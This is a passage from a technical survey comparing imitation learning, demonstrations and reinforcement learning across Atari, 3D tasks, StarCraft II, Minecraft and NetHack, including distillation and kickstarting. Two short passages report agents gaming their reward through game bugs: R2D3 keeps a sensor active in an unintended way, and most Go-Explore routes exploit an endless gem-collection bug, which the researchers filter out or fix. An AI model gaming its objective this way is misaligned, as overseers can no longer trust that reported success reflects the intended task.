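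The demonstrations do not all have to be correct. If 10% of the responses in the data's distribution succeed, and the model gives far too little probability to responses that make up only 1% of that distribution, best-of-N with a suitable N fails at most about 10% of the time. So an expert that usually fails can still teach a student enough for it to go on learning from outcome reward. Thinking Machines describe a similar division of labour, in which supervised fine-tuning makes new tokens possible and training on the student's own attempts then selects among those tokens.

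### When reward can add to the data

It is less obvious why reinforcement learning should ever beat imitation when both start from the same data. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways to train a policy on people's choices between pairs of responses. A developer can fit the policy to the choices directly, or first train a reward model to predict them and then train the policy by reinforcement learning. The second route cannot add information about what people prefer. The paper proves that both routes lead to the same policy if optimisation is perfect and the reward models can express exactly the same preferences as the policies.

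In an experiment on summarising posts, the second route had a win rate 10 to 12 percentage points higher with the same data, starting model and optimiser. Swamy and colleagues attribute this to the difference between checking a solution and producing one. Checking a path through a maze only requires seeing that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, but walking the maze requires knowing the right direction at every junction. If the checker is simpler than the policy, it takes less data to learn, and reinforcement learning then has to consider only policies that are best under some simple checker.

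Swamy and colleagues tested this explanation by removing the difference. When the summaries were only two words long, the advantage shrank to about one percentage point at most. It vanished when the reward measured word overlap with a reference summary, because a checker would need the reference, and a model that had the reference could write it out. These results support the explanation, though they come from one kind of task. They expect the advantage to be larger on tasks that require long-range planning.

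A true outcome reward, such as a test of whether a program runs, also provides information that was never in the demonstrations, an advantage that their theorem excludes.

### The ceiling on imitation

A perfect copy of an expert earns the same reward as the expert. The guarantees for cloning measure the learner's loss relative to the expert, so more demonstrations bring the learner closer to the expert's level but don't train it to do better.

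A learner can outperform the expert it copies by selecting which actions or episodes to copy. Suppose an expert chooses correctly 80% of the time at each of the 20 steps in the chain. The expert completes the chain in only 1.2% of episodes, and so does a perfect copy. A learner that always takes the expert's most common action completes it every time. This works only if the expert's errors are scattered, because a mistake that the expert usually makes is also the most common action. Outcome reward can also be used to discard failed episodes before the learner copies the rest. In a task without chance events, a perfect copy of the successful episodes would always succeed on the problems they cover.

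A learner trained with reward can also do better than any behaviour in the data. The agent that Salimans and Chen trained on *Montezuma's Revenge* scored 74,500 against the demonstration's 71,500, partly by collecting diamonds that the demonstrator had missed.

Another way past the ceiling is to improve the expert first. Xu, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond GRPO and On-Policy Distillation*, trained a 1.7-billion-parameter student on mathematics. Direct reinforcement learning brought the student to 75.9% on the MATH benchmark. Distillation from an 8-billion-parameter teacher brought it to 79.3% if the teacher had already had reinforcement learning on the task, but to less than 75.9% if it had not. The three methods ranked in the same order with two other families of models. The larger model had learned more from the outcome reward than the student could, and the student gained from this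 by copying it.

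## Experiments with human demonstrations in games where reward is rare

*Montezuma's Revenge* became the standard test of whether demonstrations can make up for missing rewards. The player guides an explorer through chambers, collecting keys and diamonds and avoiding traps and enemies. To earn the first points, the explorer must climb down a ladder, a rope and a second ladder, jump over a skull, and climb up a third ladder to reach a key in the opening room.

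Salimans and Chen estimate that random actions earn a reward about once every half a million steps. DQN scored 0 after 200 million frames. It chose an action every four frames, so it made about 50 million decisions. If a step is one decision, random play would have found the key about 100 times in that many decisions. DQN played at random only some of the time and probably found the key less often, but the estimate suggests that exploration was not its only problem and that any successes were too rare for it to learn from.

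### Keeping human play in memory

Hester, Vecerik and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations*, added a small amount of human play to DQN's training data. DQN estimates Q(s, a), the discounted future reward after taking action a in situation s, and usually takes the action with the highest estimate. It stores its experience in a replay memory and trains on samples from that memory. The new method, DQfD, also stores the human demonstrations there and never overwrites them, while new experience replaces the agent's own older experience. The agent trains on the demonstrations alone for 750,000 updates before it starts to play.

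The loss has four terms. The one-step value error is

[r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]²

where r is the reward for the action, s′ is the next situation, a′ is the action that looks best there, and the discount factor γ is 0.99. Minimising this error makes each value consistent with the next one, so the value of a reward spreads backwards one step at a time. To avoid overestimates, the current network chooses a′ and an older copy of the network supplies its value.

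The ten-step value error works the same way but compares Q(s, a) with

rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + … + γ⁹rₜ₊₉ + γ¹⁰ maxₐ Q(sₜ₊₁₀, a)

which carries the value of a reward back ten steps at once. These two terms assign credit, and on the demonstrations they do so using the rewards that the human earned.

The third term keeps the human's action a_E on top:

maxₐ [Q(s, a) + m(a)] − Q(s, a_E)

Here m(a) is 0 for the human's action and 0.8 for every other action, so the term is zero only if the value of the human's action is at least 0.8 higher than that of any other. If the human's action has a value of 2.0 and the best alternative has 1.5, the loss is (1.5 + 0.8) − 2.0 = 0.3. The demonstrations contain no data on actions the human never took. Without the margin, the values of these actions would be arbitrary, and training on the value errors would spread the highest of them to earlier situations. The margin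 applies only to human data. The fourth term is a small penalty on large weights, which limits overfitting.

Hester and colleagues tested DQfD on 42 Atari games. A person played each game 3 to 12 times, which produced 5,574 to 75,472 recorded decisions per game. They compared DQfD with a similar agent that had no demonstrations and with a network that only imitated the recordings. The scores below are each agent's average over its best three million steps.

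| Game | Human episodes | Imitation only | Reward only | DQfD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | 32,300–34,900 | 576 | 0.1 | 4,638 |
| *Pitfall* | 3,662–47,821 | 183 | 0 | 57 |
| *Private Eye* | 70,375–74,456 | 43,048 | 154 | 42,457 |
| *Hero* | 35,155–99,320 | 5,903 | 22,290 | 105,929 |
| *Road Runner* | 8,400–20,200 | 8,795 | 51,688 | 50,200 |

DQfD did better than the reward-only agent over the first million steps in 41 of the 42 games, and the reward-only agent needed 83 million steps on average to catch up. DQfD also scored higher than the human's best episode in 14 games. However, the reward-only agent ended with the higher score in 22 games, sometimes by a tiny margin. In games where rewards were common, the demonstrations mostly helped early in training.

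Pure imitation scored below the human's best episode in every game. In most games the imitator could not reproduce all of the player's choices on the recordings it had trained on. Hester and colleagues suggest that people may use information that the network doesn't receive. If so, the guarantees for cloning don't apply, because they require that the learner be able to represent the expert.

In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the demonstrations gave DQfD rewards to learn from, but it scored only a seventh as much as the weakest demonstration. It had seen whole successful episodes but could not complete one itself. Removing either the margin or the ten-step error made it worse, and two earlier methods that added human play to the memory without a margin did much worse. Copying the demonstrated actions therefore helped, in addition to seeing the rewards.

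### The same recordings with a longer view

Pohlen, Piot and colleagues (2018), in *Observe and Look Further*, got much better results from the same recordings. Their agent, Ape-X DQfD, runs 128 copies in parallel and uses a discount factor of 0.999, so a reward 500 steps away keeps 61% of its value, compared with 0.7% at 0.99. Training at this discount was unstable, so they added a loss term that penalizes updates that change the value of the next situation. They also dropped the training phase before play, drew a quarter of every batch from human data, and applied the margin only to the human's best episode.

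Ape-X DQfD scored 29,384 in *Montezuma's Revenge*. Ape-X, the agent it builds on, scored 2,500 without demonstrations, although *Distributed Prioritized Experience Replay* (2018) reports that Ape-X trained on 22.8 billion frames. With a larger network, Ape-X DQfD outscored an average human in 40 of the 42 games and the demonstrator's best episode in 34.

Since the demonstrations were the same, the rise from 4,638 to 29,384 must come from changes to the learner. Its longer time horizon probably explains part of the rise, because rewards in this game can be several hundred steps apart, but the new agent also had far more experience of its own.

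Pohlen and colleagues tested the method in six games with parts of it removed. Performance collapsed in the games with rare rewards when they removed the demonstrations, but hardly changed when they removed the margin. The human data therefore helped mainly by putting experience with rewards into the memory, where the agent could use value errors to learn which actions had led to those rewards. Pohlen and colleagues think the margin mattered less than in DQfD because it covered only one episode. In *Seaquest*, where random exploration works well, the demonstrations did not help and may have done harm.

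### Imitation without the actions

DQfD needs a recording of every button press, which ordinary gameplay videos don't contain. In *Playing hard exploration games by watching YouTube* (Aytar, Pfaff and colleagues, 2018), an agent learned from such videos, which also lacked rewards and differed from its own screen in size and colour. For each of three games, the researchers trained a network on three videos to estimate the time between two frames, or between a frame and a snippet of sound. The network learned to respond to the player's position, enemies and collected items, and to ignore differences between the videos.

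They then placed a checkpoint every 16 frames along a single video. The agent earned half a point whenever its screen was similar enough, as measured by the network, to one of the next two checkpoints, and it was trained with reinforcement learning to collect these points.

| Game | No demonstration | Checkpoints only | Checkpoints and game reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | 0 | 37,233 | 58,175 |
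| *Pitfall* | 0 | 54,912 | 76,813 |
| *Private Eye* | first two rewards only | 98,213 | 98,763 |

The checkpoints split one long task into hundreds of short ones, each with its own reward. The agent still had to learn which buttons to press by trial and error, but it no longer had to find the route or connect an action to a distant reward. Adding the game's own reward raised the score by about half in *Montezuma's Revenge* and barely changed it in *Private Eye*. As in cloning, the agent is trained to follow a pointless detour in the demonstration as much as a necessary step.

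Other records of human play can also supply intermediate goals. *Int-HRL* derives them from eye-tracking data, on the assumption that players look at the objects that matter.

### One demonstration, played from the end

Salimans and Chen used their single demonstration only for starting points, working backwards from its end, and the agent learned from reward alone which actions to take. They recorded about 15 minutes of play with a tool that let them rewind the game and correct their mistakes. They moved the starting point back whenever at least 20% of attempts matched the demonstration's score from that point on.

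Training took two weeks on 128 graphics processors. The agent scored 74,500 points. It also discovered that a key reappears after enough time, which Salimans and Chen had not known, and used this to continue by a different route. Training an agent to match the demonstrator's actions would not have encouraged this.

Training took too much computation for Salimans and Chen to repeat the run and see how reliable the method was. They also failed to find settings that worked for *Gravitar* and *Pitfall*.

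An Atari game without added randomness always responds to the same button presses in the same way, so an agent can succeed by memorising a route. Salimans and Chen tested their agent with "sticky actions", a standard disturbance in which the game repeats the previous action with probability 0.25 at every frame. Its average score fell to 10,000. They report that people also do worse under such disturbances, but by a smaller margin.

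### Tasks that change every time

One of the main criticisms that the researcher Arthur Juliani made of this work in 2018 was that it relied on determinism. Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues (2019) responded in *Making Efficient Use of Demonstrations to Solve Hard Exploration Problems* with eight tasks in a simulated 3D world. The agent sees the world in first person and chooses among 46 actions. Its starting position and the positions or colours of objects change in every episode, so repeating a demonstrator's actions does not work. In seven of the tasks, the only positive reward is a large apple that ends the episode.

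Three people provided 100 demonstrations of each task. The new agent, R2D3, combines these with a recurrent network, which can retain information from earlier observations.

| Task | What the agent must do | Average human episode, in frames | R2D3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseball | Knock an object off a stand with a stick and open a door with it | 492 | Better than average demonstrator |
| Drawbridge | Choose the best route over a network of bridges | 641 | Better than average demonstrator |
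| Navigate Cubes | Dig through a wall of blocks and find a ramp | 638 | Better than average demonstrator |
| Push Blocks | Push a block of the right colour into a recess | 683 | Learned |
| Remember Sensor | Fetch a block that matches a sensor seen earlier | 853 | Failed |
| Throw Across | Throw one object over a gap and carry another around it | 464 | Failed |
| Wall Sensor | Touch an object to a sensor on the wall | 280 | Better than average demonstrator |
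| Wall Sensor Stack | Stack two objects so that one stays against a sensor | 521 | Learned, using a bug |

Behaviour cloning with the same network failed on all eight tasks. R2D3 without demonstrations never earned a positive reward, even after billions of steps. A version with demonstrations but no memory, which is close to DQfD, also failed. A cloner has to choose correctly throughout a layout it has never seen, after training on only 100 demonstrations, while R2D3 only has to reach the apple occasionally and can then learn from the reward.

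R2D3 has no margin term, so it uses the demonstrations only as experience for learning values. Each item in a training batch comes from the human data with a fixed probability, and Gulcehre and colleagues trained 120 agents to compare four settings of this probability. A probability of 1/256 worked best on four of the six tasks that R2D3 could learn, and the setting made little difference on the other two. With 32 items per batch, that is one human sequence in every eight batches on average. Gulcehre and colleagues suspect that with larger shares the agent overfits to the demonstrations and generalises less well to new layouts. This may matter less in Atari games, where Pohlen and colleagues used a share of one quarter, because each episode starts in nearly the same way.

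In Push Blocks, this small share of demonstrations directed R2D3's early exploration towards blocks and recesses without showing it which block mattered. After about 5 billion steps, the agent without demonstrations wandered randomly around the room, while R2D3 stayed in the relevant area and pushed the blocks much more often. By 12 billion steps, R2D3 often pushed a block into the recess, but it had not learned that the colour had to match. It did not start learning from reward until about 20 billion steps.

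In Wall Sensor Stack, the agent found it could keep the sensor active by pressing an object against it in a precise way, which none of the demonstrators had done. After Gulcehre and colleagues fixed this bug, the agent learned to stack the objects as intended.

### Search in place of a human

If a demonstration mainly saves exploration, a good enough search should be able to replace the human, and *Go-Explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2019) showed that it can. The method keeps an archive of the situations it has reached and the route to each. It repeatedly picks one, restores the game to that point, and presses mostly random buttons for 100 steps. It adds any new situations to the archive and replaces a stored route when it finds a better one. To keep the archive small, it shrinks each screen to an 11-by-8 grid with a few shades of grey and treats identical grids as one situation.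 This search phase uses no neural network.

Ecoffet and colleagues attribute the failures of earlier exploration methods to two problems that the archive avoids. An agent can lose track of a promising area and forget how to get back to it. It can also fail to return because it keeps taking random actions on the way.

The search produces fixed sequences of button presses, which fail as soon as the game behaves differently. A second phase uses these sequences as demonstrations for Salimans and Chen's method and adds random disturbances during training. Training succeeded in only 40% of attempts with one demonstration, but in all five attempts with ten. The agents averaged 43,763 points in *Montezuma's Revenge* with sticky actions, more than the 34,900 scored by the human expert in the DQfD recordings.

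In the runs that completed the first level, the search took 640 million frames on average to find a route. Turning ten such routes into a reliable policy took another 4.35 billion frames, so learning to carry out a known solution reliably was a large part of the work. Training on reward in this phase also removed wasted movements from the routes.

In 51 of the 57 search runs that completed the first level, the best-scoring route exploited a bug that lets the player stay in a treasure room and collect gems indefinitely, so Ecoffet and colleagues removed these routes before training. The method did much better when people specified which features define a situation. A later version in *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020) used the room, position, level and keys instead of the shrunken screen, and averaged 1,731,645 points, more than the human record of 1.2 million.

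### Restoring the game at will

Go-Explore, like the single-demonstration method, depends on restoring saved states. Ecoffet and colleagues answer the objection that a physical robot cannot do this by arguing that developers train most robots first in simulators, which can. They argue that only the finished policy has to cope with randomness. The blog post *go explore* (2018) describes the scores as impressive despite the method's many assumptions about training.

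A deterministic search can still produce routes that no policy could follow reliably. Ecoffet and colleagues give the example of crossing a busy highway in a simulator where the traffic never varies. The search would find a way to run straight across, and because that is shorter than using the bridge, only this dangerous route would become a demonstration. They suggest supplying more varied routes, or training with randomness from the start.

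Ecoffet and colleagues later built a version that does not restore the game. It trains a policy to travel back to situations in the archive, partly by imitating its own successful attempts. Using the same human knowledge of the game, this version averaged 97,728 points in *Montezuma's Revenge* and 20,093 in *Pitfall*. The version that restores the game searches much more efficiently and scored far higher in both, but the 97,728 points in *Montezuma's Revenge* are still well above what the earlier agents achieved with human demonstrations.

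### How good the demonstrator must be

A demonstration's score is a poor measure of its usefulness. The recording by Salimans and Chen reached 71,500 points without completing the third level of *Montezuma's Revenge*. One set of Go-Explore's demonstrations scored only 35,200 to 51,900, but all completed that level. Later levels are nearly identical to the third, so agents trained on these demonstrations continued through them and averaged 666,474 points. Ecoffet and colleagues attribute the difference to what the demonstrations covered, although their agents also had ten demonstrations instead of one.

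When rewards are frequent, an agent can learn to outperform a weak demonstrator. The person who recorded the *Breakout* demonstrations for Hester and colleagues never scored more than 79. Pure imitation scored 3.5, while DQfD scored 308. The same person never won a game of *Pong*, but DQfD won easily.

A weak demonstrator hurts learning more when rewards are rare, because failed episodes give the agent no success to learn from. In Throw Across, one of the two tasks that R2D3 failed to learn, only 54% of the human demonstrations succeeded. Gulcehre and colleagues collected another 30 demonstrations, and every agent they trained on the full set of 130 solved the task.

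## Large game-playing systems that began from human play

The agents in the Atari and 3D experiments learned from at most a few hours of human play per task. Game servers and video sites hold far more human play for popular games, enough for an agent to become fairly competent by behaviour cloning, without any reward. Researchers can then compare this agent with the same agent after reinforcement learning, and with one trained from reward alone.

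### *StarCraft II*

*StarCraft II* is a war game in which two players gather resources, build bases and armies, and try to destroy each other's buildings. A game lasts about ten minutes and takes thousands of actions, each chosen from about 10²⁶ possibilities. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, trained an agent called AlphaStar to play it. The main reward was 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, without discounting.

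AlphaStar first learned to play StarCraft II by imitating the top 22% of players in 971,000 recorded games, then very strong players in 16,000 games they had won. The resulting agent ranked above 84% of human players on the game's official online service. After 44 days of reinforcement learning against current and past versions of itself and against agents trained to find its weaknesses, it ranked above 99.8%.

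Human play also guided the reinforcement learning. An agent that has learned to fight with ground units will at first do worse if it builds aircraft, because it doesn't yet know how to use them. It therefore learns from wins and losses to avoid aircraft before it can discover what they are good for. To prevent this, Vinyals and colleagues kept a frozen copy of the cloned policy and penalised the agent for the KL divergence between its action probabilities and the copy's. The penalty applies at every step, so the agent keeps trying what people do even when doing so doesn't yet help it win. The researchers also took strategies from human games, such as the order of a player's first 20 buildings and units, and sometimes gave the agent extra reward for following them.

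They tested these uses of human data one at a time, in a simplified version of training with one map and one pairing of armies. Elo ratings measure relative strength, and a bot that never acts has a rating of 0.

| Use of human data | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| None, reward only | 149 |
| Cloning only | 936 |
| Cloning, then reward | 1,020 |
| Cloning, then reward with the penalty | 1,400 |
| Cloning, then reward with the penalty and human strategies | 1,540 |

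Without human data, the agent was weaker than the game's "very easy" built-in bot, which had a rating of 418. The "elite" bot had a rating of 603, and DeepMind (2019) places that bot at about the level of a human in gold, the third of seven leagues. Training the clone with reward added only 84 points, and adding the penalty that kept the agent close to human play raised the rating by another 380. Starting from the clone was therefore not enough, and much of the benefit of the human data came from directing exploration during reinforcement learning.

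After copying human play, the agent still needed credit assignment to learn which actions won games. It evaluated its actions using a second network that predicted the game's result. When this network was also given information about the opponent's units during training, the agent won 82% of games against a fixed set of opponents, compared with 22% without that information.

The tests of human data ran for at most 10 billion steps, or a little over two days at the system's usual speed of about 50,000 steps per second. They therefore do not show what an agent without human data could learn in 44 days.

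### *Minecraft*

Online videos of *Minecraft*, a game of digging and building in a randomly generated world, show what players saw but not which keys they pressed. In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) recovered the missing actions with an inverse dynamics model, a network that infers each action from the frames before and after it. This is easier than predicting what a player will do next, because the later frames show the action's effect. They trained the network on 1,962 hours of play by paid contractors whose key presses were recorded, and it correctly identified 90.6% of key presses in games not used for training. A later test suggested that 100 hours would have been about as useful.

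They used this network to label about 70,000 hours of online video and trained a policy on the labelled video by behaviour cloning. The policy could chop down trees, turn the logs into planks and make a crafting table, which takes a skilled player about 50 seconds and 970 actions. But it made only 0.19 tables per hour, while the contractors made 5.44. After further cloning on recordings of contractors building a house, it also made wooden and stone tools. Stone tools take a skilled player 2.3 minutes and 2,790 actions.

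Baker and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to teach the agent to make a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes, or 12,000 actions. A skilled player usually needs more than 20 minutes. The agent earned a reward for each item on the way, from logs to iron tools to diamonds, so training did not have to trace a single final reward back through the whole episode.

| Starting policy | Result of reinforcement learning |
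|---|---|
| Random | Almost no reward, only occasional sticks |
| Clone of all the videos | Iron ore and furnaces, but no smelted iron |
| Clone with further training on early-game videos | Diamond pickaxe in 2.5% of episodes |
| The same, without a penalty for leaving the cloned policy | Nothing beyond crafting tables |

The random policy failed at the first item. Collecting a log requires holding down the attack button for 60 consecutive steps, and a policy that presses it half the time succeeds about once in a billion billion attempts (2⁻⁶⁰). The second agent probably failed for a similar reason further on. Its training videos had included smelting, but Baker and colleagues suggest that it was too unlikely to smelt iron even when it had the materials. In the theory's terms, the clone lacked coverage of that step. Training on the early-game videos gave the clone no visibly new skills but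 made it more reliable at the ones it had, and with reinforcement learning it then learned to obtain diamonds.

The best agent made an iron pickaxe in over 80% of episodes and collected diamonds in almost 20%, compared with 57% and 15% for human players with the same goal. The humans made a diamond pickaxe more often than the agent, in 12% of episodes.

Without the penalty, the agent lost the later skills before it could use them, while it was still learning to collect logs. As in AlphaStar, the human data had to keep influencing the agent throughout training.

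The policy managed this long task with very little memory. *Spatial Reasoning and Planning for Deep Embodied Agents* (2024) points out that the policy sees only the last 128 frames, or 6.4 seconds. The items an agent is carrying show its progress, which may be why the policy could stay on course without remembering its earlier steps.

### Diamonds without demonstrations, or without practice

*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) describes an agent called Dreamer that learned to find diamonds in *Minecraft* without human play. Every copy trained on the game succeeded within 100 million steps. Dreamer trains a world model, a network that predicts what will happen after each action, and learns its behaviour from those predictions. The result is not directly comparable with that of Baker and colleagues, because Dreamer used different controls. Baker and colleagues had their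 agent use a mouse and keyboard, as people do, which makes success by chance much less likely.

In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) kept the demonstrations but removed practice in the game. Their agent, Dreamer 4, used the same mouse and keyboard controls but learned only from 2,541 hours of the contractors' recordings. It first learned a world model and cloned the contractors, then improved by reinforcement learning inside the world model, again with a penalty for moving away from the cloned policy.

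Each imagined episode began from a moment in a human recording, so the agent could practise the late stages of the task without first reaching them. Salimans and Chen's agent similarly started near the end of a demonstration. The recordings also supplied rewards for intermediate tasks. During testing, the agent received a fixed sequence of instructions specifying which task to do next.

Dreamer 4 made an iron pickaxe in 29% of 1,000 hour-long test episodes and found diamonds in 0.7%. The older policy from Baker and colleagues, trained only by cloning, rarely got further than making sticks. A stronger cloned policy, which started from Google's vision-language model Gemma 3, made an iron pickaxe in 11% of episodes. Practice in the world model helped more at later milestones than at earlier ones, where cloning already did well.

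The diamond rate is still far below the nearly 20% that Baker and colleagues reached in ten-minute episodes after 1.3 million episodes of practice in the real game. In the world model's predictions, inventory items sometimes became unclear or changed, which may have made the longest sequences hard to learn.

### *NetHack*

Cloning has done less well in *NetHack*, a 1987 dungeon game that generates a new dungeon for each game and often lasts tens of thousands of steps. Researchers usually clone AutoAscend, a program of handwritten rules that won a 2021 competition for *NetHack* agents. It takes little compute to run, so they can record as many of its games as they like.

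*Dungeons and Data* (Hambro, Raileanu and colleagues, 2022) released over 3 billion of the bot's recorded steps and trained the first clones in the table below. *NetHack is Hard to Hack* (Piterbarg, Pinto and Fergus, 2023) tried larger networks and labels that show which of its 11 strategies the bot was following. *Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning in Single-Agent Games* (Tuyls, Madeka and colleagues, 2023) trained on up to 55 billion steps. Scores depend on the player's character, and the Human Monk is one of the easier ones.

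| Clone | Character | Clone's score | Bot's score | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hambro and colleagues | Random | 554 | 10,105 | 5% |
| Hambro and colleagues | Human Monk | 1,058 | 17,274 | 6% |
| Piterbarg and colleagues | Random | 1,318 | 8,556 | 15% |
| Tuyls and colleagues | Human Monk | 7,784 | 17,274 | 45% |

Piterbarg and colleagues concluded that scale alone would not close the gap, because a larger network did worse and the benefit of more games levelled off. But they trained each network for only 48 hours on one graphics processor. Tuyls and colleagues got much better results with more computation, though their trend still levels off well below the bot's score. In seven of eight Atari games, by contrast, their clones matched the expert.

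Part of the difference arises because the clone cannot see or remember everything the bot uses. AutoAscend keeps track of earlier events in the game, and Tuyls and colleagues found that a clone's predictions improved considerably as they extended its memory to about 4,000 steps. The predictions improved again when the clone could see the inventory, which was hidden from earlier clones. The guarantees for cloning require that the clone be able to represent the expert, and it cannot do so without this information.

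The clones also fail to follow the bot's long-term plan. According to *Playing NetHack with LLMs* (2024), AutoAscend stays on the first level of the dungeon until its character is strong enough, then descends quickly. Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues found in *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (2024) that an earlier clone by Tuyls and colleagues rarely left the first level. The clones of Piterbarg and colleagues lasted 5,000 to 8,000 turns on average, compared with nearly 20,000 for the bot, so many probably died before the second part of the plan. Compounding errors would produce this result, but missing information could too.

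Hambro and colleagues found that reward alone did better than copying alone. With random characters, reinforcement learning from scratch scored 868, cloning scored 554, and the combination scored 1,282. A *NetHack* player earns points often, so even an agent that starts at random has rewards to learn from. Wołczyk and colleagues started from a much better clone, which scored about 5,000 as a Human Monk. Ordinary reinforcement learning made it worse, but adding kickstarting, a penalty that keeps the agent close to the clone, raised its score to over 10,000. This was a record for a neural network at the time, but well below the bot's 17,274.

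Hambro and colleagues also collected 1.5 million human games, including about 22,000 wins, but without the key presses. They labelled the actions with an inverse dynamics model, as Baker and colleagues did, but trained it on random play, which covers only a tiny part of the game. The clone trained on these labels scored 5 points. Adding the human games to reinforcement learning raised the score from 868 to 884, well within the variation between runs.

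### Evidence from a few expensive runs

AlphaStar's final result comes from one large training effort. Its three main agents, one for each of the game's armies, trained together and played against each other, although the *Reporting Summary* for Vinyals (2019) counts them as independent experiments. Their results are therefore better evidence that the method works for different armies than that a second attempt would succeed. Each rating in the tests of human data is based on 11,000 games, which measures a trained agent's strength precisely but doesn't show how much that strength would change if the training were repeated.

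The *NetHack* experiments give some idea of this variation, because Hambro and colleagues trained each method ten times. For reinforcement learning from scratch, the standard deviation between runs was 200 points, nearly a quarter of the average score. If AlphaStar's training varied as much, the 84 points that reward added without the penalty could be due to chance, but the gap of nearly 1,400 points between the agents with all the human data and those with none would be too large for chance to explain.

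Some of the *NetHack* runs stalled for a long time and then improved suddenly when the agent discovered a useful behaviour, such as praying when it was starving. A short run from a random start can therefore make reward look less useful than it is.

A cloned network, unlike a random one, has already learned to recognise trees, tools and enemies, so better exploration cannot explain all of its advantage in *Minecraft*. The effect of the penalty for moving away from the cloned policy is easier to assess, because the agents trained with and without the penalty start from the same network. The penalty made a large difference in all three games, in experiments by three different teams.

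## Experiments on copying from one reinforcement-learning agent to another

A trained agent has some advantages over a human demonstrator. It can play for as long as researchers want, and it can supply an action for any situation, along with a value or probability for every alternative. Researchers also know how it learned. If it learned from reward alone, it had to do its own credit assignment. Researchers can then train a student to copy the agent and measure how much of the agent's skill the student acquires and how much training this takes.

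### Recording what an agent has learned

In *Policy Distillation*, Rusu, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2015) copied DQN agents that had each learned to play one Atari game. They let the trained agent play, with 5% random actions for variety, and recorded every screen with the agent's value Q(s, a) for each available action. These values contain the results of credit assignment. In Key-to-Door, for example, an accurate Q is higher for picking up the key than for walking past it, even though the door is still far away. The student learned from the recordings by supervised learning, without reward.

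The researchers compared three targets for the student. It could reproduce the values themselves, predict only the action with the highest value, or match a set of probabilities calculated from the values:

π_T(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)/τ) / Σ_b exp(Q(s, b)/τ)

Here τ is the temperature. Distillation in image recognition usually raises it, which gives more probability to the teacher's second and third choices. Action values needed a low temperature instead, because a single button press rarely changes the future score by much. If two actions have values of 2.00 and 2.03, a temperature of 1 gives them probabilities of 49% and 51%, while a temperature of 0.01 gives 5% and 95%. Of the four temperatures Rusu and colleagues tried, 0.01 worked best.

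In *Breakout*, students trained to match these probabilities reached 95% of the teacher's score, compared with 78% for those trained to predict the best action and 34% for those trained to reproduce the values. Squared error on the values gives little weight to the small differences that determine which action is best.

The students could also be much smaller than the teacher, which had 1.7 million parameters. The scores below are geometric means over ten games.

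| Student's parameters | Share of teacher's size | Score relative to teacher |
|---|---|---|
| 428,000 | 25% | 108% |
| 113,000 | 7% | 102% |
| 62,000 | 4% | 84% |

Some losses were much larger than the average, and in *Space Invaders* the smallest student kept only 21% of the teacher's score. Still, small networks do considerably worse when they learn directly from reward than when they copy a teacher. Rusu and colleagues suggest that a network learning from reward needs extra capacity because it must represent a long series of changing policies, while a student represents only the last one. Each student learned from 500 hours of the teacher's play, less than half of what the teacher had needed.

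### One student for several games

Copying helped even more when one network had to learn several games. A DQN trained on the rewards of three games reached 83.5% of the scores of three separate agents, while a network of the same design that copied those agents reached 117%. In preliminary tests with ten games, DQN did no better than chance on most. A student four times the size of one teacher, trained to copy all ten teachers, reached 89% of their scores. Rewards differ widely in scale between games and can interfere with one another during training, but the action probabilities that a student copies always lie between 0 and 1.

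*Actor-Mimic* (Parisotto, Ba and Salakhutdinov, 2015) developed a similar method at the same time. The student chose the actions during training, and each game's expert provided the target probabilities. One network the size of a single expert learned eight games, and its performance stabilized after about 5 million frames of each, while the experts had trained for up to 50 million. Its average scores ranged from 28% of the expert's in *Seaquest* to 288% in *Atlantis*.

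Parisotto and colleagues also used a larger student, trained on 13 games, as the starting point for learning new games from reward. After 3 million frames of *Breakout*, the student scored 216, compared with 29 for a randomly initialized network. They suggest that experience with *Pong*, another paddle-and-ball game, helped. In *Robotank*, a first-person tank game unlike any of the others, the student learned more slowly than the randomly initialized network.

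### Kickstarting

To let a student surpass its teacher, Schmitt, Hudson and colleagues (2018), in *Kickstarting Deep Reinforcement Learning*, combined copying with reward. The student plays, and at every situation s it reaches, its loss is

L = L_reward − λ Σₐ π_T(a | s) log π_S(a | s)

where L_reward is the ordinary reinforcement-learning loss, π_T is the teacher's policy and π_S the student's. The sum, with its minus sign, is the cross-entropy between the two policies. It differs from the forward KL divergence only by an amount that depends on the teacher, so it pulls the student towards the teacher's probabilities in the same way. The weight λ starts high and fades to zero. At first the student gets guidance at every step, long before any reward arrives, and later it learns from reward alone.

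AlphaStar's penalty for departing from human play works similarly, but its reference policy is an earlier copy of the agent, whereas a kickstarting teacher can be a network of any design. The survey *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a similar term in the early training of DeepMind's Adaptive Agent, with a teacher of 23 million parameters.

Schmitt and colleagues tested kickstarting on DMLab-30, a set of 30 tasks in simulated 3D worlds. The tasks include finding food, navigating mazes and playing laser tag. A score of 100 means human-level performance on every task.

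| Agent | Score after 1 billion frames | Score after 10 billion frames | Frames needed to score 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, reward only | 21.6 | 39.7 | Not reached |
| Large network, reward only | 31.1 | 51.9 | 8.14 billion |
| Large network, taught by the small one | 39.4 | 56.9 | 5.31 billion |
| Large network, taught by a specialist for each task | 51.0 | 73.8 | 0.85 billion |

The student taught by the small network matched its teacher's final score in about a tenth of the frames and finished 43% above it. Its lead over the same large network trained on reward alone shrank from 55% after half a billion frames to 10% after ten billion, so a weak teacher mostly saved time. With specialist teachers, the student reached a score of 50 almost ten times faster than without a teacher, and its final score was 42% higher. These counts exclude the teachers' training frames. Kickstarting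 therefore requires few frames overall only for researchers who already have a teacher or can use it for many students.

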